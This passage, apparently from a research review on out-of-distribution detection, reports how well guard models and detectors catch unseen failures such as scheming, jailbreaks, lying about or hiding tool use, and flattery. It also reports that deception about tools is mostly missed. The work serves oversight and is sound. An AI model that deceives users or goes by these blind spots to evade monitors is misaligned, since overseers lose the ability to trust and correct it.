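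These embeddings are raw, and whitening them could make the change larger relative to normal variation if the change lies in a direction where embeddings usually vary little. Fine-tuning on examples of the edit could also help, as it did for COOD+ in detecting misused variables. Changing the base model without either step may not be enough.

### Unfamiliar alignment failures

Conversations in which a chatbot schemes or lies are a much larger departure from normal data than a typo. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether monitors can detect such failures without having seen that kind before. A guard model is a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many known failures that few are certain to be new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their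 own guard model on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and used those seven kinds for testing.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google:

| Failure | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
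|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
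| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The last row excludes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the paper includes in its averages. The paper's averages are therefore higher, at 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% for the best combination, but its gain from combining the scores is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the last row.

Adding both detectors works best on average, but the Mahalanobis distance alone does better on the two kinds of deception about tools and on insecure code. These are also the failures that every method mostly misses. A lie about a function call may involve only a few tokens, so it is the closest example in MOOD to a small edit. The ensemble does slightly worse than a single guard model.

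To combine the scores, Feng and colleagues add a multiple of the OOD score to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

λ is set to the largest value that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. This requires no examples of the new failures. However, a guard model score that strongly indicates a conversation is safe can cancel out a high OOD score, which might explain some of the misses.

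A general instruction-following model that rated the safety of conversations from 0 to 100 worked less well, catching only 13.6% of the seven new failures on average. It occasionally gave safe conversations low ratings, which required a strict threshold.

A large shift can be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% when combined with perplexity. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its false alarm rate to 7.6%. The Mahalanobis detector had caught only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code, so a detector that reliably flags one large shift may still miss another.

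The researchers repeated the experiments on three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. Larger base models generally did better, but adding OOD detection could make up for a large difference in size. The best combination built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own. More varied training data helped less reliably. Training on several other kinds of failure at once noticeably improved results for scheming and hidden tool use, but had little extra effect on most of the others.

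### Which results can be compared

Rows with the same letter in the table below use the same test inputs and the same target. Results under different letters shouldn't be ranked against each other. All results are AUROCs except those for MOOD.

Even within the same lettered group, comparisons between base models need care when the target is errors or faulty code. Each model is scored on its own mistakes, so a higher AUROC may mean that its mistakes are easier to recognise. Sternfeld and colleagues' results have only one row because the tasks they could use differed between models. Only groups A, B, C and J involve small edits, and none of these compares a language model with a code model.

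| Group | Study | Base model | Size of change | Target | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* | RoBERTa | One misspelled word | Changed input | Confidence | 0.577 |
| A | *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* | GPT-2 | One misspelled word | Changed input | Perplexity | 0.439 |
| B | Suresh and colleagues | Small GPT-2 | Typos in 20% of words | Changed input | Entropy / Mahalanobis | 0.573 / 0.762 |
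| C | Yan and colleagues (Python) | GraphCodeBERT | One misused variable | Changed input | COOD / COOD+ | 0.492 / 0.979 |
| D | Chen and colleagues | RoBERTa, pretrained | New background | New source | Mahalanobis | 0.933 |
| D | Chen and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | New background | New source | Mahalanobis | 0.723 |
| E | Ievtushenko and colleagues | CodeBERT | New repair, project or year | New source | Diagonal Mahalanobis / nearest neighbours | 0.547 / 0.739 |
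| F | Ievtushenko and colleagues | CodeBERT | Mixed familiar and new code | Model errors | CodeBERT distance | 0.593 |
| F | Ievtushenko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mixed familiar and new code | Model errors | CodeBERT distance | 0.556 |
| G | Rathnasuriya and colleagues | RoBERTa | None | Model errors | Confidence / dropout / ensemble | 0.574 / 0.613 / 0.519 |
| G | Rathnasuriya and colleagues | CodeBERT | None | Model errors | Confidence / dropout / ensemble | 0.552 / 0.624 / 0.507 |
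| H | Rathnasuriya and Yang | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | Model errors | Confidence / dropout / ensemble | 0.621 / 0.621 / 0.580 |
| H | Rathnasuriya and Yang | CodeLlama-7B | None | Model errors | Confidence / dropout / ensemble | 0.615 / 0.615 / 0.559 |
| I | Rathnasuriya and Yang (HumanEval+) | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | Faulty code | Perplexity | 0.621 |
| I | Rathnasuriya and Yang (HumanEval+) | CodeLlama-7B | None | Faulty code | Perplexity | 0.666 |
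| J | Sternfeld and colleagues | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen3-Coder | One to three characters, or one token | Faulty code | Probe | About 0.70 for each |
| K | Campos and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | New programming language | Faulty code | Confidence / probe | 0.755 / 0.790 |
| K | Campos and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | New programming language | Faulty code | Confidence / probe | 0.691 / 0.693 |
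| L | Feng and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | New kind of failure | Unsafe conversation | Guard / guard + both detectors | 31.3% / 39.2% caught |
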